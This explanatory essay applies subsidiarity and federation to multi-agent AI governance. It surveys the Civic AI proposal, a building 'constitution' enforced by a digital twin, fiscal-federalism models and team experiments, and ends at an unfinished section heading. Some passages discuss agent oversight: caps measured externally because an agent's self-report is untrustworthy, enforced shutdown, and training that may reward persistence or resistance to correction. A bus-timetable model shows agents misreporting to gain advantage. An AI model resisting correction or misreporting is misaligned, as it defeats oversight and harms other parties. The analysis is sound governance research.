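# Subsidiarity and Federation in Governing Many AI Agents

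## What are subsidiarity and federation, and how would they apply to AI agents?

Subsidiarity and federation are ideas from political thought about how to divide authority. Subsidiarity is the presumption that a decision belongs to the most local unit able to make it. Federation is an arrangement in which self-governing members accept common rules for some matters and keep control of the rest. Philosophers, popes and constitution-makers developed both ideas for families, guilds, cities and states. Some researchers now want to apply them to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over several steps, usually on someone's behalf. When agents with different owners share an environment, no owner can give orders to all of them, but somebody still has to settle which agent decides what and which rules bind everyone.

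### Agents and their principals

Unlike a simple chatbot, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step towards its task, acts with the tools it has, observes what happened and repeats, perhaps with a different approach. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework for the Australian government. A large language model does the planning, and the software around it turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back.

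An agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation accountable for it. An agent can also start other agents, and Reid and colleagues would generally give these only some of the parent agent's permissions.

An agent that serves its principal perfectly can still do damage. Suppose two hospital groups' purchasing agents each secure scarce stock for their own wards, as their principals wanted, and leave a third hospital with nothing. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, distinguished two kinds of alignment in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a September 2025 talk to the AI company DeepMind. "Vertical alignment" is an agent's loyalty to its principal, and "horizontal alignment" is whether many such agents help people, and each other, to cooperate. Subsidiarity and federation are proposals about horizontal alignment.

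According to Reid and colleagues, much of what organisations already know about governing people carries over to agents, including narrow permissions, separate duties and audit trails. Some of it does not, because agents can act faster than a human supervisor can step in, and a design flaw can affect every copy of an agent at once. Dismissal and liability deter employees but not agents, so an identifiable human or organisation has to answer for each agent.

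### Subsidiarity

The classic statement of subsidiarity comes from Catholic social teaching, in Pope Pius XI's *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931). Pius complained that the associations between the individual and the state had nearly collapsed, and that the state had taken on their burdens and was overwhelmed. He granted that large bodies now had to do some things that small ones once did, but he called it "a grave evil and disturbance of right order" to give a larger association work that a smaller one can do. He also argued on practical grounds that a state that leaves lesser matters to subordinate groups has more strength for the things only it can do. The larger body still owes the smaller ones help, as long as it does not absorb them.

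The European Union turned subsidiarity into a legal test. Under *Article 5* of the Treaty on European Union, where the Union and its member states share competence, the Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves, at central, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Both conditions must hold, so the Union may not take over a job that member states can do adequately, even if it would do the job somewhat better.

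It is doubtful that this test restrains anyone much. The European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity* describes an early-warning procedure in which the institution that wrote a draft law must review it if national parliaments with a third of the allotted votes object within eight weeks. That has happened three times. The European Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to collective action, while denying that it breached the principle, and kept the other two. A working paper for the Parliament found in 2021 that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching subsidiarity. The paper attributed this to political bias and suggested an independent chamber of national constitutional judges. Bias seems a more natural explanation than the possibility that drafters weed out the worst proposals before anyone can object, because the central institutions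 apply the test to themselves with wide discretion. A coordinating agent that decided for itself when local agents had failed would be in much the same position.

The version of subsidiarity that applies most easily to AI agents is more modest than the Pope's. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, treats the principle as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit. Anyone who wants to move a task or power to the centre must show that the centre would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively. This presumption differs from a fixed list of who does what, and from the rule that everyone affected by a decision should have a part in making it, which some writers also call subsidiarity.

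Follesdal finds the pattern outside Europe too. The Confucian philosopher Mencius gave the family the first duty to care for people who could not care for themselves. The community came next, and the ruler was responsible only when both had failed. In early Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, a dissatisfied tribal head could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction, which gave the chief a reason to serve the tribes' interests.

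Da Silva and Weinstock's *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept* notes that most definitions of subsidiarity apply the presumption in favor of the local unit only where that unit can deal with the problem. This proviso matters for AI agents because their capability is uneven. They do well at programming, where a test quickly exposes a mistake, and worse at legal work or long-range planning, where errors may stay hidden and compound. An agent could therefore deserve the presumption for some parts of its job but not others.

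The other qualification concerns whom the presumption protects. On some theories, subsidiarity protects the local unit from interference, largely regardless of how that unit treats the people inside it. On others, local authority is valuable only as far as it serves individual persons. Follesdal finds the person-centred theories easier to justify, though they give weaker support to local control. The choice looks easier for agents than for states, because we need not assume that a scheduling program has a right to run its own affairs. The reason for leaving a decision with it has to come from the interests of the people it serves and the people its decisions affect.

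Follesdal adds that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are given, a limit that no redesign removes. It can help decide who should pursue an agreed aim. But if one agent's principal wants cheap housing built on a flood plain and another's wants the plain kept empty, a preference for local decisions does not resolve their disagreement.

### Federation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes federal orders as combining shared rule and self-rule. A federation in the strict sense is a federal order with a constitution that neither the members nor the common government can change alone, and a common government that acts directly on citizens. In a confederation, which is looser, members may typically leave, the centre has only the powers they delegate, and its decisions bind the members but do not directly bind their citizens.

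Writers on AI use "federation" for both federations and confederations, but the difference matters. The thirteen American states tried a confederation in 1781 and found its central government too weak to enforce law, organise defence or secure trade among them. The constitution that took effect in 1789 let the central government enforce its decisions and apply them to individuals. An agreement among the owners of AI agents resembles the 1781 confederation if any owner can quit and the agreement reaches the agents only through their owners.

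Federal orders are also unstable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and tend to drift towards break-up or a unitary state. In 1861, John Stuart Mill argued that a federation needed mutual sympathy among its members, rough equality of strength, and no member so powerful that it could do without the others. He also wanted an umpire independent of both levels of government to settle disputes over jurisdiction, though many scholars think courts in this role tend to favour the central government anyway. Mill's conditions may be hard for a federation of agents to meet. One company's agents may run on far more computing power than everyone else's, and it is unclear what sympathy among agents would mean, unless it means sympathy among their principals.

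### Three settings

How much subsidiarity and federation apply to AI agents depends on who governs the agents that interact. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a company that runs a claims-processing pipeline can set each agent's objectives and permissions and change them at any time. It may well leave decisions to its most specialised agents. This would be a kind of subsidiarity, but it resembles decentralisation in a unitary state, which the central legislature can typically revoke at will.

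Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. Each organisation still governs its own agents. None can directly control the others' agents, so trust between the organisations depends on the shared framework, and new failures arise because the members want different things. Reid and colleagues apply the term whether the rules come from an agreement among the participants or from a mediating party, such as a marketplace operator. A political theorist would hesitate to call a marketplace federated if its members had no say in the operator's terms, because they would have little share in governing it.

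The remaining setting is the open internet, where persistent agents meet counterparties under no common authority. The sensible default there is for an organisation to distrust counterparties and to contain and verify each interaction. Some order can still develop if participants voluntarily adopt common standards and build public infrastructure to support them. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, meaning that one system has several independent centres of decision. An organisation enters this setting, or the federated one, because it chooses to deploy agents there, not because of its technical skill.

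Deliberate coordination among companies' agents was still rare by mid-2026, Reid and colleagues concluded after consulting insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and startups. Coding agents started helper agents to work on parts of a task, and different employees' assistants sometimes interacted through a shared calendar or document. But Reid and colleagues had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Consumers moved faster because they don't need a compliance department's approval, and their personal agents had begun to act as users of companies' customer services. Proposals for federations of agents are therefore meant to govern a kind of coordination that is not yet common.

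### The Civic AI proposal

The most explicit of those proposals is Civic AI, a project that Tang leads with Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. *6-Pack of Care* (Tang and Green, 2025), a podcast, introduced the framework and a book about it. The framework starts from care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that begins from relationships and needs, and in particular from the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto. The "6-Pack" is a set of six design principles, five of which concern how a system should look after people. The sixth, which the project calls symbiosis, addresses the danger that a system might look after people so well that nobody can remove it afterwards.

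Tang's name for a local agent is a *kami*, after the Shinto spirits that belong to one river or one grove and have no ambition to run the forest. Software has no such nature, as the project concedes, so engineers have to build the limits in. Civic AI asks for these:

- A public rulebook states what the agent is for, whose consent it needs and when it must shut down.
- Caps apply to its computing power, its reach and the time it keeps data. If it exceeds a cap, it pauses and a review follows. Outside infrastructure does the measuring, because an agent's own report of its consumption is worth little.
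- The agent has an end date by default, and it cannot keep running without a current attestation.
- It may not widen its scope without fresh authority and the consent of the local community.
- It joins treaties with its peers, with machine-readable terms for sharing data, settling disputes, repairing harm and handling appeals.
- It acts locally first, and passes a matter up only when the local unit cannot fix the problem.

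Civic AI points out that caps and timers constrain an agent only while it runs, when training may already have rewarded persistence or resistance to correction. The project therefore proposes that communities help with the evaluations and feedback that shape the system before release. It also notes that an agent can become dangerous within its assigned field by gaining too much leverage there.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked Tang whether the society of AIs would be egalitarian or hierarchical. Tang replied in September 2025 that it would be neither. A steward for continental climate models has a wider scope than one for a local irrigation system, but it does not command the smaller one. The agents would coordinate by the rule "solve issues locally when possible; escalate via shared protocols when necessary". A larger system may convene smaller ones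 temporarily, but it may not set permanent policy for them, and participants keep the right to contest, audit and leave. In political theory, this is a fairly loose confederation.

In the talk, Tang also defends subsidiarity on the ground that it protects the "autonomy and purpose" of each kami. This is a slip, or at least an ambiguity, because taken literally it makes the purpose of subsidiarity to protect the unit, which is the less convincing version of the principle. Civic AI gives a better account when it treats churches, unions, neighbourhood associations and local governments as the primary actors and the kami as scaffolding for them. On that view, the most local unit able to decide is often a group of people, and an agent that bypasses them violates subsidiarity.

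An arrangement that gives neighbourhood associations so large a role could be too slow for AI agents. Civic AI proposes two lanes. Citizens' assemblies and contracts slowly set the limits, including the conditions that force a pause, and the agent acts within them at machine speed without asking again. This seems workable for routine decisions, but it depends heavily on the people who set the limits. The project acknowledges that institutions nobody has built yet would have to decide who draws the boundaries of "local" and who has the authority to escalate. Several of Tang's readers also objected that agents without such limits would outcompete agents with them, and the project claims only "partial protection" against an unbounded system.

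### A flood-relief agent, step by step

To illustrate its rules, Civic AI applies them to the River-Steward, a hypothetical agent that helps a community after a fictional flood.

The agent starts with a licence that confines it to post-flood relief for six weeks. It deletes personal data after 90 days unless the person concerned chooses to have the data transferred. It then signs a regional aid treaty with its peers. The treaty covers common data formats, safety alerts, and a way to hand over an appeal when a complaint is someone else's responsibility.

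During the six weeks, a housing problem comes up that crosses a border. The River-Steward passes it to a regional steward, logs the reason for the handoff and how long it lasts, and keeps the rest of its work. In week six, the agent gives its maps, tests and institutional records to the housing office, as its contract requires. Private interaction histories do not pass to the successor. Someone tests that the service will continue, and then the agent shuts down, with a log entry for the switch-off and an archive of its ledger. The operators would have practised such a handover beforehand, since Civic AI's general rules call for exit drills twice a year.

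The design separates the agent from the duty. The River-Steward retires, and the public obligation to house people passes to an office that predates the flood and will outlast it.

Some details do not quite fit, though. Data kept for 90 days would outlast an agent that runs for 42, and Civic AI does not specify who holds the data after the agent ends. The reason for escalating the housing case is also not entirely clear. In one place the project tells a local agent to pass up any problem it cannot fix, but in another it limits this to harms to life, safety or livelihood that the agent cannot handle. The housing case may meet either description, but it is a regional matter because part of the problem lies across the border, outside the River-Steward's remit, however capable the agent is. The European test captures this more directly than a test of local ability does, because it refers to the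 scale or effects of an action.

The example gives the local agent a remit, a deadline and a retirement, but specifies none of these for the regional steward above it. Presumably the same rules apply to the steward. Otherwise it could become the permanent centre that the scheme exists to prevent.

### What has run so far

Civic AI reports no results involving treaty-bound kami. Its home page lists four "proof points": a case from Taiwanese public policy, a technical argument that bounded systems are easier to govern, work on civic participation, and a study of AI in long-term care.

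The Taiwanese case is the most substantial. In response to a wave of scam advertisements with faked celebrities, the government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to help set the agenda. It then brought together 447 demographically representative citizens at 44 virtual tables, where AI systems transcribed and facilitated the discussions and summarised the proposals. In a speech at Oxford, Tang (2026) reported that 85 percent of participants endorsed the core package and that scam ads impersonating real people fell by 94 percent within a year. But people did the deliberating, and the legislature changed the law. No AI agent held a local remit, signed a treaty or passed a case up to a higher level. The case is evidence that citizens can set rules for technology at reasonable speed, which the slow lane needs, but it has no bearing on whether agents can divide authority among themselves.

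ROOST, an open-source initiative against child sexual abuse material, comes nearer to a federation. As Tang describes it, partners such as Bluesky, Roblox or Discord can train local detection models suited to their own settings and share what those models learn, instead of all relying on one company's tool. Tang calls these models kami. They classify content, which is a much narrower job than planning and acting over several steps. ROOST is therefore better evidence for combining local control with shared knowledge than for how agents might settle disputes.

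The research project closest in subject to the River-Steward is *AI Agents for Long-Term Disaster Recovery* (Wang, 2026), which uses the town of Lumberton, North Carolina, as its case study. It aims to give communities access to recovery information scattered across dozens of federal agencies, databases and policy documents. According to the project's poster, federal aid ends after 18 to 24 months, but recovery takes about a decade, and no system tracks how the community is doing once the programmes close. With its six-week remit, the River-Steward would also end too early unless the housing office carried on its work. The plan therefore depends on a handover that no one appears to have tried with an agent of this kind.

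### Entrenched rules for building agents

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026), a research agenda from Cardiff University, starts from a similar diagnosis but relies on a different solution. It describes a building as a society of negotiating parties. Occupants, owners, operators and regulators have conflicting interests, and AI agents increasingly act for each of them. Making every agent safe on its own does not settle what happens when the agents bargain over the same heating system.

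Ghoroghi proposes a constitution, meaning a machine-readable set of higher-order rules. These rules bind every agent admitted to the building, whoever made it, and govern how the parties make and change ordinary rules, such as tariffs and comfort bands. Amending them takes a more demanding procedure than amending an ordinary rule. Machinery separate from the agents enforces them while the system runs.

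That machinery is a digital twin, a computer model of the building that checks the agents' decisions before they reach the physical equipment. Suppose the ordinary rules set a range of permitted temperatures and allow a tenant's agent to relax it by up to one degree. When the agents agree on a command to the heating system, the twin predicts how it would affect the rooms. If the result would break a rule, the command does not execute, and the building falls back on a control policy that engineers certified in advance. If the command executes, monitoring continues in case the prediction was wrong.

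Civic AI also includes enforcement, through external caps and automatic shutdown, so it differs from Ghoroghi's proposal in emphasis. Its agents cooperate through treaties between peers, and each community can write its own rules and leave. In Ghoroghi's building, a common set of rules applies directly to every agent and no party can change it alone, which makes the arrangement a federation in the strict sense, or close to one. It also depends on the fact that important decisions in a building have to pass through a valve or a switch. Ghoroghi counts the built environment among the few domains where this kind of control is available. Much of a flood-relief agent's work is advising and referring people, which doesn't pass through any such physical control.

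The twin can also be wrong, because its sensors drift and its calibration can be off. Ghoroghi accepts that a constitution inherits the faults of whatever enforces it. The agenda's open research questions include who audits the twin and what recourse a party has when the twin wrongly blocks a command. Ghoroghi claims only that an imperfect check is different in kind from having no check, just as an imperfect court is different from having no court.

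Unlike Civic AI, the agenda also has a test for which rules to entrench. A rule belongs in the constitution when the worst harm from letting the present parties change it exceeds the worst harm from the rigidity and delay of entrenching it. The test adapts an idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who weighed the harm people suffer from decisions made without their agreement against the time and effort of reaching agreement. Ghoroghi compares worst cases instead of expected outcomes because nobody can put defensible probabilities on energy prices over the 25 years that a renovation has to pay for itself. The harm from changing a rule typically falls on people who are absent or not yet there. For example, a landlord and a tenant can reach a local agreement to skimp on insulation that harms the next tenant.

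## Which decisions should stay with a local agent?

A presumption in favour of the local agent needs an account of what can rebut it. *Quadragesimo Anno* left that to judgement, and the European treaty refers only to an action's "scale or effects". Economists have been more exact, and their work suggests four things to check before moving a decision: who has the relevant knowledge, who else the decision affects, whether doing the work once for everybody takes fewer resources, and whether the local agent can do it well.

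### What pulls a decision up or down

Local knowledge is the usual reason for leaving a decision with a local agent, but it is a strong reason only when the knowledge is hard to pass on or the agent passing it on has a reason to distort it. An agent that books appointments for one clinic can learn which patients never turn up before ten, but it could send everything it knows to a coordinator. A decision-maker with all the information can in principle do at least as well as several that each have part of it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses this idea to define a measure, the tax, which is the difference between how well one agent does with a whole problem and how well two agents do when each holds part of it and they have to talk. The tax can be negative, because a language model with all the facts may still answer badly.

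Spillovers, the effects of a decision on parties outside the agent's remit, weigh against leaving the decision with a local agent. A local decision-maker that counts only its own gains and losses will do too little of what helps its neighbours and too much of what harms them. But the decision does not always have to move. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes a remedy called a matching grant. The central government pays a share of what a local government spends on, say, a park that outsiders also use, and the share rises with the spillover. The local government still decides how big the park should be. Similarly, a city could charge delivery agents for the congestion they cause and still let them choose their routes.

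Economies of scale are probably a weaker argument for centralising decisions among agents than among governments. A village can't afford its own hydrologist, but its agent may run on the same model as the regional coordinator's. When something is expensive, such as a detailed flood simulation, one body can run it and let every local agent consult the results while still making its own decisions.

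Competence, the proviso in most definitions of subsidiarity, is the hardest of the four to observe, and most formal models simply assume it.

The decisions that should stay local also change over time. *Securing Subsidiarity*, a paper on how authority moves between levels of government, gives the example of air pollution, which local bodies can handle until it grows and drifts across the border. Agents can spread much faster than factories, so a division of authority that made sense for fifty agents may need review when there are fifty thousand.

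### Oates's decentralisation theorem

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates stated the case for local provision as a theorem. It applies to a public good that each jurisdiction's residents consume separately and that costs the same whichever level of government supplies it. Local governments that each supply the efficient amount for their own residents do at least as well as a central government that supplies one uniform amount everywhere, and strictly better if the efficient amounts differ.

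The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Nothing spills over from one jurisdiction to another.
- The centre has no cost advantage.
- The centre has to supply the same level to everyone.
- Local governments choose the level that is efficient for their residents.

Under these assumptions, the proof is simple. Local governments could each choose the uniform level if it suited them, so the freedom to differ can't leave them worse off. The theorem is useful because it identifies which assumptions have to fail before centralising makes sense.

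*Optimal fiscal federalism* describes the choice between central and local provision as a balance between two inefficiencies, uniformity under central provision and spillovers under local provision. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Besley and Coate worked this out in 2003 for two communities with different tastes. Local provision is better when spillovers are weak, because the gain from tailoring outweighs the loss from ignoring the neighbours, and central provision is better when spillovers are strong. However, *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) found that stronger spillovers can narrow the centre's advantage. If local governments already spend more than the centre would, stronger spillovers increase everyone's benefit from that spending.

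Of the assumptions in Oates's theorem, the one that fits AI agents worst is that a central government sets the same policy everywhere. Economists usually defend it by arguing that a central government knows less about local wishes and that citizens expect it to treat them equally. But a coordinating agent can send a different setting to each of a thousand districts with almost no extra effort. If it also knew what each district needed, the theorem would give no reason to leave the decision with the districts. So for agents, the argument depends on whether the coordinator can get the information that the local agents have.

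### Two bus timetables

A small example shows what is at stake. Two agents each run the buses of one district, and their routes meet at a shared station. The eastern district would do best with a departure 2 minutes past the hour, and the western district with one at 8 minutes past. Each district loses the square of the distance between its actual departure and its ideal. Passengers who change buses have to wait, so the two districts together also lose the square of the gap between departures. If the eastern bus leaves at *x* and the western bus at *y*, the total loss is

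(*x* − 2)² + (*y* − 8)² + (*x* − *y*)².

| Arrangement | Departures | Loss from missing the ideals | Loss from the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts alone | 2 and 8 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Uniform timetable | 5 and 5 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Each moves a third of the way to the other | 4 and 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

No other pair of departures improves on 12. With departures at 4 and 6, moving either bus slightly closer to the other would create a loss for its own district exactly equal to the gain from narrowing the gap.

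The ranking of the first two rows depends on how much the gap matters. If the gap cost were *k* times as large, acting alone would cost 36*k* and the uniform timetable would still cost 18, so independence would be better whenever *k* was below one half. This is a simple version of Besley and Coate's result. But the best compromise would cost 36*k*/(1 + 2*k*), which is lower than both for any positive *k*. People debating whether to centralise or decentralise can easily miss this option, because the agents keep separate timetables but follow a common rule about how far to compromise.

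They don't need a coordinator to apply the rule, but they do need each other's ideal departures. This is a weakness, because an agent can gain by misreporting its ideal. Suppose each district bears half the loss from the gap. If both agents report honestly, each district loses 6, of which 4 is for missing its ideal and 2 is for the gap. If the eastern agent reports an ideal of 0 instead of 2, the rule moves the departures to about 2.7 and 5.3. The eastern district's loss then falls from 6 to 4, but the western district's rises from 6 to about 10.7, and the total rises from 12 to about 14.7.

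If the western agent is honest, zero is the eastern agent's most profitable false report. But the western agent has the same incentive to exaggerate. If each gives the report that serves it best given the other's, they end up claiming 1 minute before the hour and 11 minutes past. The buses then leave at 3 and 7 minutes past, and the total loss is 18. The exaggeration eliminates the whole advantage over a uniform timetable, which needs no reports.

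A charge could fix this, but someone would have to calculate and collect it. If the eastern agent had to pay for the 4.7 that the western district loses from the false report, it would lose more than the 2 it gains.

A simpler arrangement is to drop the rule and let each agent set its own departure in its own district's interest. If the agents know each other's true ideals, they settle at 3.5 and 6.5, for a total loss of 13.5, which is worse than the honest compromise but considerably better than the gamed one.

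### When coordination requires a centre

In practice, agents may not know each other's true ideals. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) studies a firm with this problem. Each of its two divisions earns more when its decision fits local conditions, and also when the two decisions are close together. Only a division's manager knows its local conditions, and the manager cares more about the division than about the firm. Managers can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check whether it is true. The firm can commit in advance to who makes the decisions, but not to how it will use the managers' reports. Either the managers report to a headquarters that maximises total profit and makes both decisions, or they talk to each other and then each makes their own.

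Alonso and colleagues show that a strong need for coordination is not enough reason to move decisions to headquarters, because that need also changes what people are willing to reveal. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought headquarters should take over once coordination mattered enough, and dismissed a large firm without a managerial hierarchy as "little more than a federation of autonomous offices".

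Managers tell headquarters more than they tell each other, since headquarters at least wants their division to do well. But as coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes a compromise. The managers expect this and exaggerate more, so headquarters learns less. Meanwhile, the managers have more to lose from a mismatch, so they listen to each other more and have less reason to exaggerate when they talk. Headquarters' informational advantage shrinks and eventually vanishes.

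Matouschek and colleagues find that decentralisation can be better even when coordination is extremely important. With two equal divisions, it is always better if the managers' interests are sufficiently aligned with the firm's. They conclude that an independent headquarters is the right choice when both the managers' bias towards their own divisions and the need for coordination are large.

General Motors is the paper's example of coordination without command. In 1923 the company's president, Alfred Sloan, set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each general manager kept control of their own division.

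I would expect two of the model's assumptions to matter when it is applied to AI agents, and they pull in opposite directions.

The firm in the model cannot commit to a rule, but a software coordinator perhaps can, if its operator publishes the code and cannot secretly change it. This would strengthen the case for central control, because economists have shown that with full commitment, a well-designed central rule never does worse than decentralisation. The model also assumes that headquarters has no interests of its own. If the coordinator belonged to one of the companies it coordinates, that assumption would not hold, and the case for leaving decisions with the local agents would be stronger than the model implies.

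### How to tell whether a local agent is competent

Every agent in these models is competent, but real agents vary a great deal in ability. There are three common ways to find out how good an agent is.

Tests are the easiest way to judge an agent's competence, but general tests are poor predictors of how well it will do a particular job. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared models' scores on a general intelligence index with their average success as single agents on six sets of practical tasks. The correlation was 0.45, so the index accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in success. A test closer to the job would predict success better, but it would still miss unusual local conditions. A test of how well an agent serves its own principal also doesn't measure the agent's effects on its neighbours.

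A track record shows how an agent performed in real conditions, but it is weak evidence about rare events and goes out of date when a developer replaces the agent's underlying model. People also have to be able to assess the record. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority can be legitimate if people do better by following it, which they can judge from its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that this works only while people can still assess the results for themselves. They might not be able to do so with a vastly more capable system.

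The third way is to ask the agents. Under the contract net protocol, which Reid G. Smith published in 1980, an agent with a task to hand out announces it, other agents bid, and the announcer awards the contract to the best bidder. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes this as allocating tasks "by negotiation rather than command". Bidding uses up-to-date local knowledge, such as how busy an agent is. But a bid is a self-report, so it has the same weakness as the bus agents' reports. Agents with different owners may well gain from overstating their abilities, unlike Smith's machines, which were working together on a common problem. Even when agents bid honestly, the one that most overestimates itself will often make the best bid.

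It makes sense to combine the methods by testing agents for admission, taking bids from those that pass, and keeping a record that counts against those that promised more than they delivered.

The level of competence required of a local agent matters as much as how that competence is measured. If every decision went to the *most* competent agent, a sufficiently strong coordinator would end up making all of them. Rost calls the pressure to expand such a system's mandate "structural and unrelenting". A standard like the European one avoids this concentration of decisions because a local agent that is good enough keeps the decision.

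Authority can also differ from one decision to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes specifying, for each class of decision, either one agent with authority or a method of combining several agents' answers. A clinic's agent could then make the final decision on appointment times but have only one vote on how to share an ambulance.

### What experiments with teams of agents show

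Kim and colleagues ran the largest early controlled comparison of centralised and decentralised teams on practical tasks, covering 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every team the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In *independent* teams, the agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In *centralised* teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. The table shows how each structure changed success relative to a single agent.

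| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The task mattered far more than whether the agents were coordinated centrally or debated with each other. Financial analysis splits into parts, so one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short chain of steps, but the teams divided it up anyway and used their budget on messages.

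The most robust finding was that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a success rate of around 45%. There were exceptions. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already did well, and centralised teams did 19% worse on command-line tasks, where it succeeded only 34% of the time.

In this study, errors were amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, so the larger figures are weaker evidence for a supervisor than they appear.

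*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to five agents on coding projects with twenty subtasks each. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in the other the agents claimed them as they went along. The median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent for teams with assigned work, but only 0.88 times for self-organising teams. The self-organising teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work, because agents overwrote each other's files or started on a function before the code it depended on existed. Their one advantage was that other agents could pick up a slow agent's work, and the typical delay fell from 2.64 seconds to 1.42.

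Mieczkowski and colleagues present this as a contrast between centralised and decentralised teams, but it can also be read as support for subsidiarity. The agents with assigned work had no supervisor, and each was free to act within a clear remit, roughly as the members of a federation are under its constitution.

Agachan and colleagues tested whether a manager should have the authority to demand revisions. Their teams wrote market reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could send work back and once with a manager that could only comment, with everything else identical. Reports scored slightly higher for usefulness when the manager could only comment, 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5. Teams whose manager could demand revisions used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. The first drafts were indistinguishable, but when the manager demanded a revision, the writer kept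 most of the text and added words like "may" and "could". AI judges did the scoring, and two human raters who checked 20 of the pairs disagreed with each other, so the gap in quality is less certain than the change in the text. Agachan and colleagues suggest that authority helps when the manager can verify something and hurts when it can only offer an opinion, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

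A little structure may be enough for local agents to coordinate themselves. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs with teams of 4 to 256 agents. The best arrangement fixed the order in which agents acted and let them choose their own roles. It beat central control by 14% and complete autonomy by 44%. Some agents also sat out voluntarily, an encouraging sign that local agents may recognise their limits. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle conflicts over goals without any discussion. Five of the seven models agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round. The other two did not, so an owner can't assume that a stranger's agent can do the same.

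Small differences between structures may be due to chance. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared functionally identical versions of a team, and single runs still differed by as much as 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher quality can also come with lower efficiency. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), agents sharing a workspace scored 94 for quality and 45 for efficiency, while a single agent scored 92 and 81.

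The larger limitation is that the agents in these experiments shared a goal. The studies measure the losses from dividing work, and none includes an agent like the eastern bus agent, which gains by misleading its neighbour. The results support clear remits and checkable supervision within a team, but they don't show whether the same structures would work between agents with rival owners.

### Who counts as local?

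All of this assumes we already know which agent is local, which the principle of subsidiarity doesn't specify. Suppose an agent has to decide when to close a city park for repairs, and the park is used mostly by suburban families. The city is nearest, but the closure affects the suburbs more. Somebody has to draw the boundary of the local unit before the decision can be left to it, and whoever does so largely determines the decision.

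A stronger form of the objection is that whenever local control is right, it is right for some further reason, such as better knowledge or a fairer say for the people affected. If so, we might as well appeal to that reason directly and drop subsidiarity.

Follesdal finds a version of subsidiarity in Aristotle, who assigned tasks to households, villages and the city. Aristotle's households subordinated women and slaves, and a principle that protects the household's authority does nothing for them. Follesdal concludes that it matters a great deal who may identify the units and their aims. With AI agents, a vendor could easily end up with that power. If the vendor defines "local" as one customer's account, harm to the customer's neighbours is outside every agent's remit.

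One reply is that subsidiarity was only meant to assign the burden of proof, which is useful when there is little evidence, as there usually is with a new kind of agent. This is a fairly good answer to the objection that subsidiarity is redundant, but it doesn't help with the park example, where two units can both claim to be local.

Another reply is to draw a separate boundary for each decision, according to whom it affects. Political scientists have long studied overlapping, single-purpose jurisdictions, such as a water district that covers parts of several towns. Keeping track of them all is a nuisance for people, but software could do it easily. The two bus agents could keep control of their own routes, with a joint rule only for the connection at the station. But somebody must predict a decision's effects before drawing its boundary, and the affected parties may disagree about the prediction.

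The remaining reply is to accept that the first boundary will be partly arbitrary and to make it easy to challenge. *Securing Subsidiarity* describes how governments keep control of authority they have delegated by defining its scope, monitoring its use, taking part in decisions and keeping the power to revoke it. An agent's remit could include all of these controls and an expiry date. Agents have no homelands to lose, and their remits are much easier to revise than provincial borders.

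That makes the problem more manageable for agents than for states, but someone still has to hear the challenge, and an agent or vendor with a stake in the boundary is a poor choice. Civic AI leaves this job to institutions that don't exist yet. Until they do, people whom no agent represents are most at risk, because they can't contest a boundary they don't know about.

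## When should a local agent pass a decision up?

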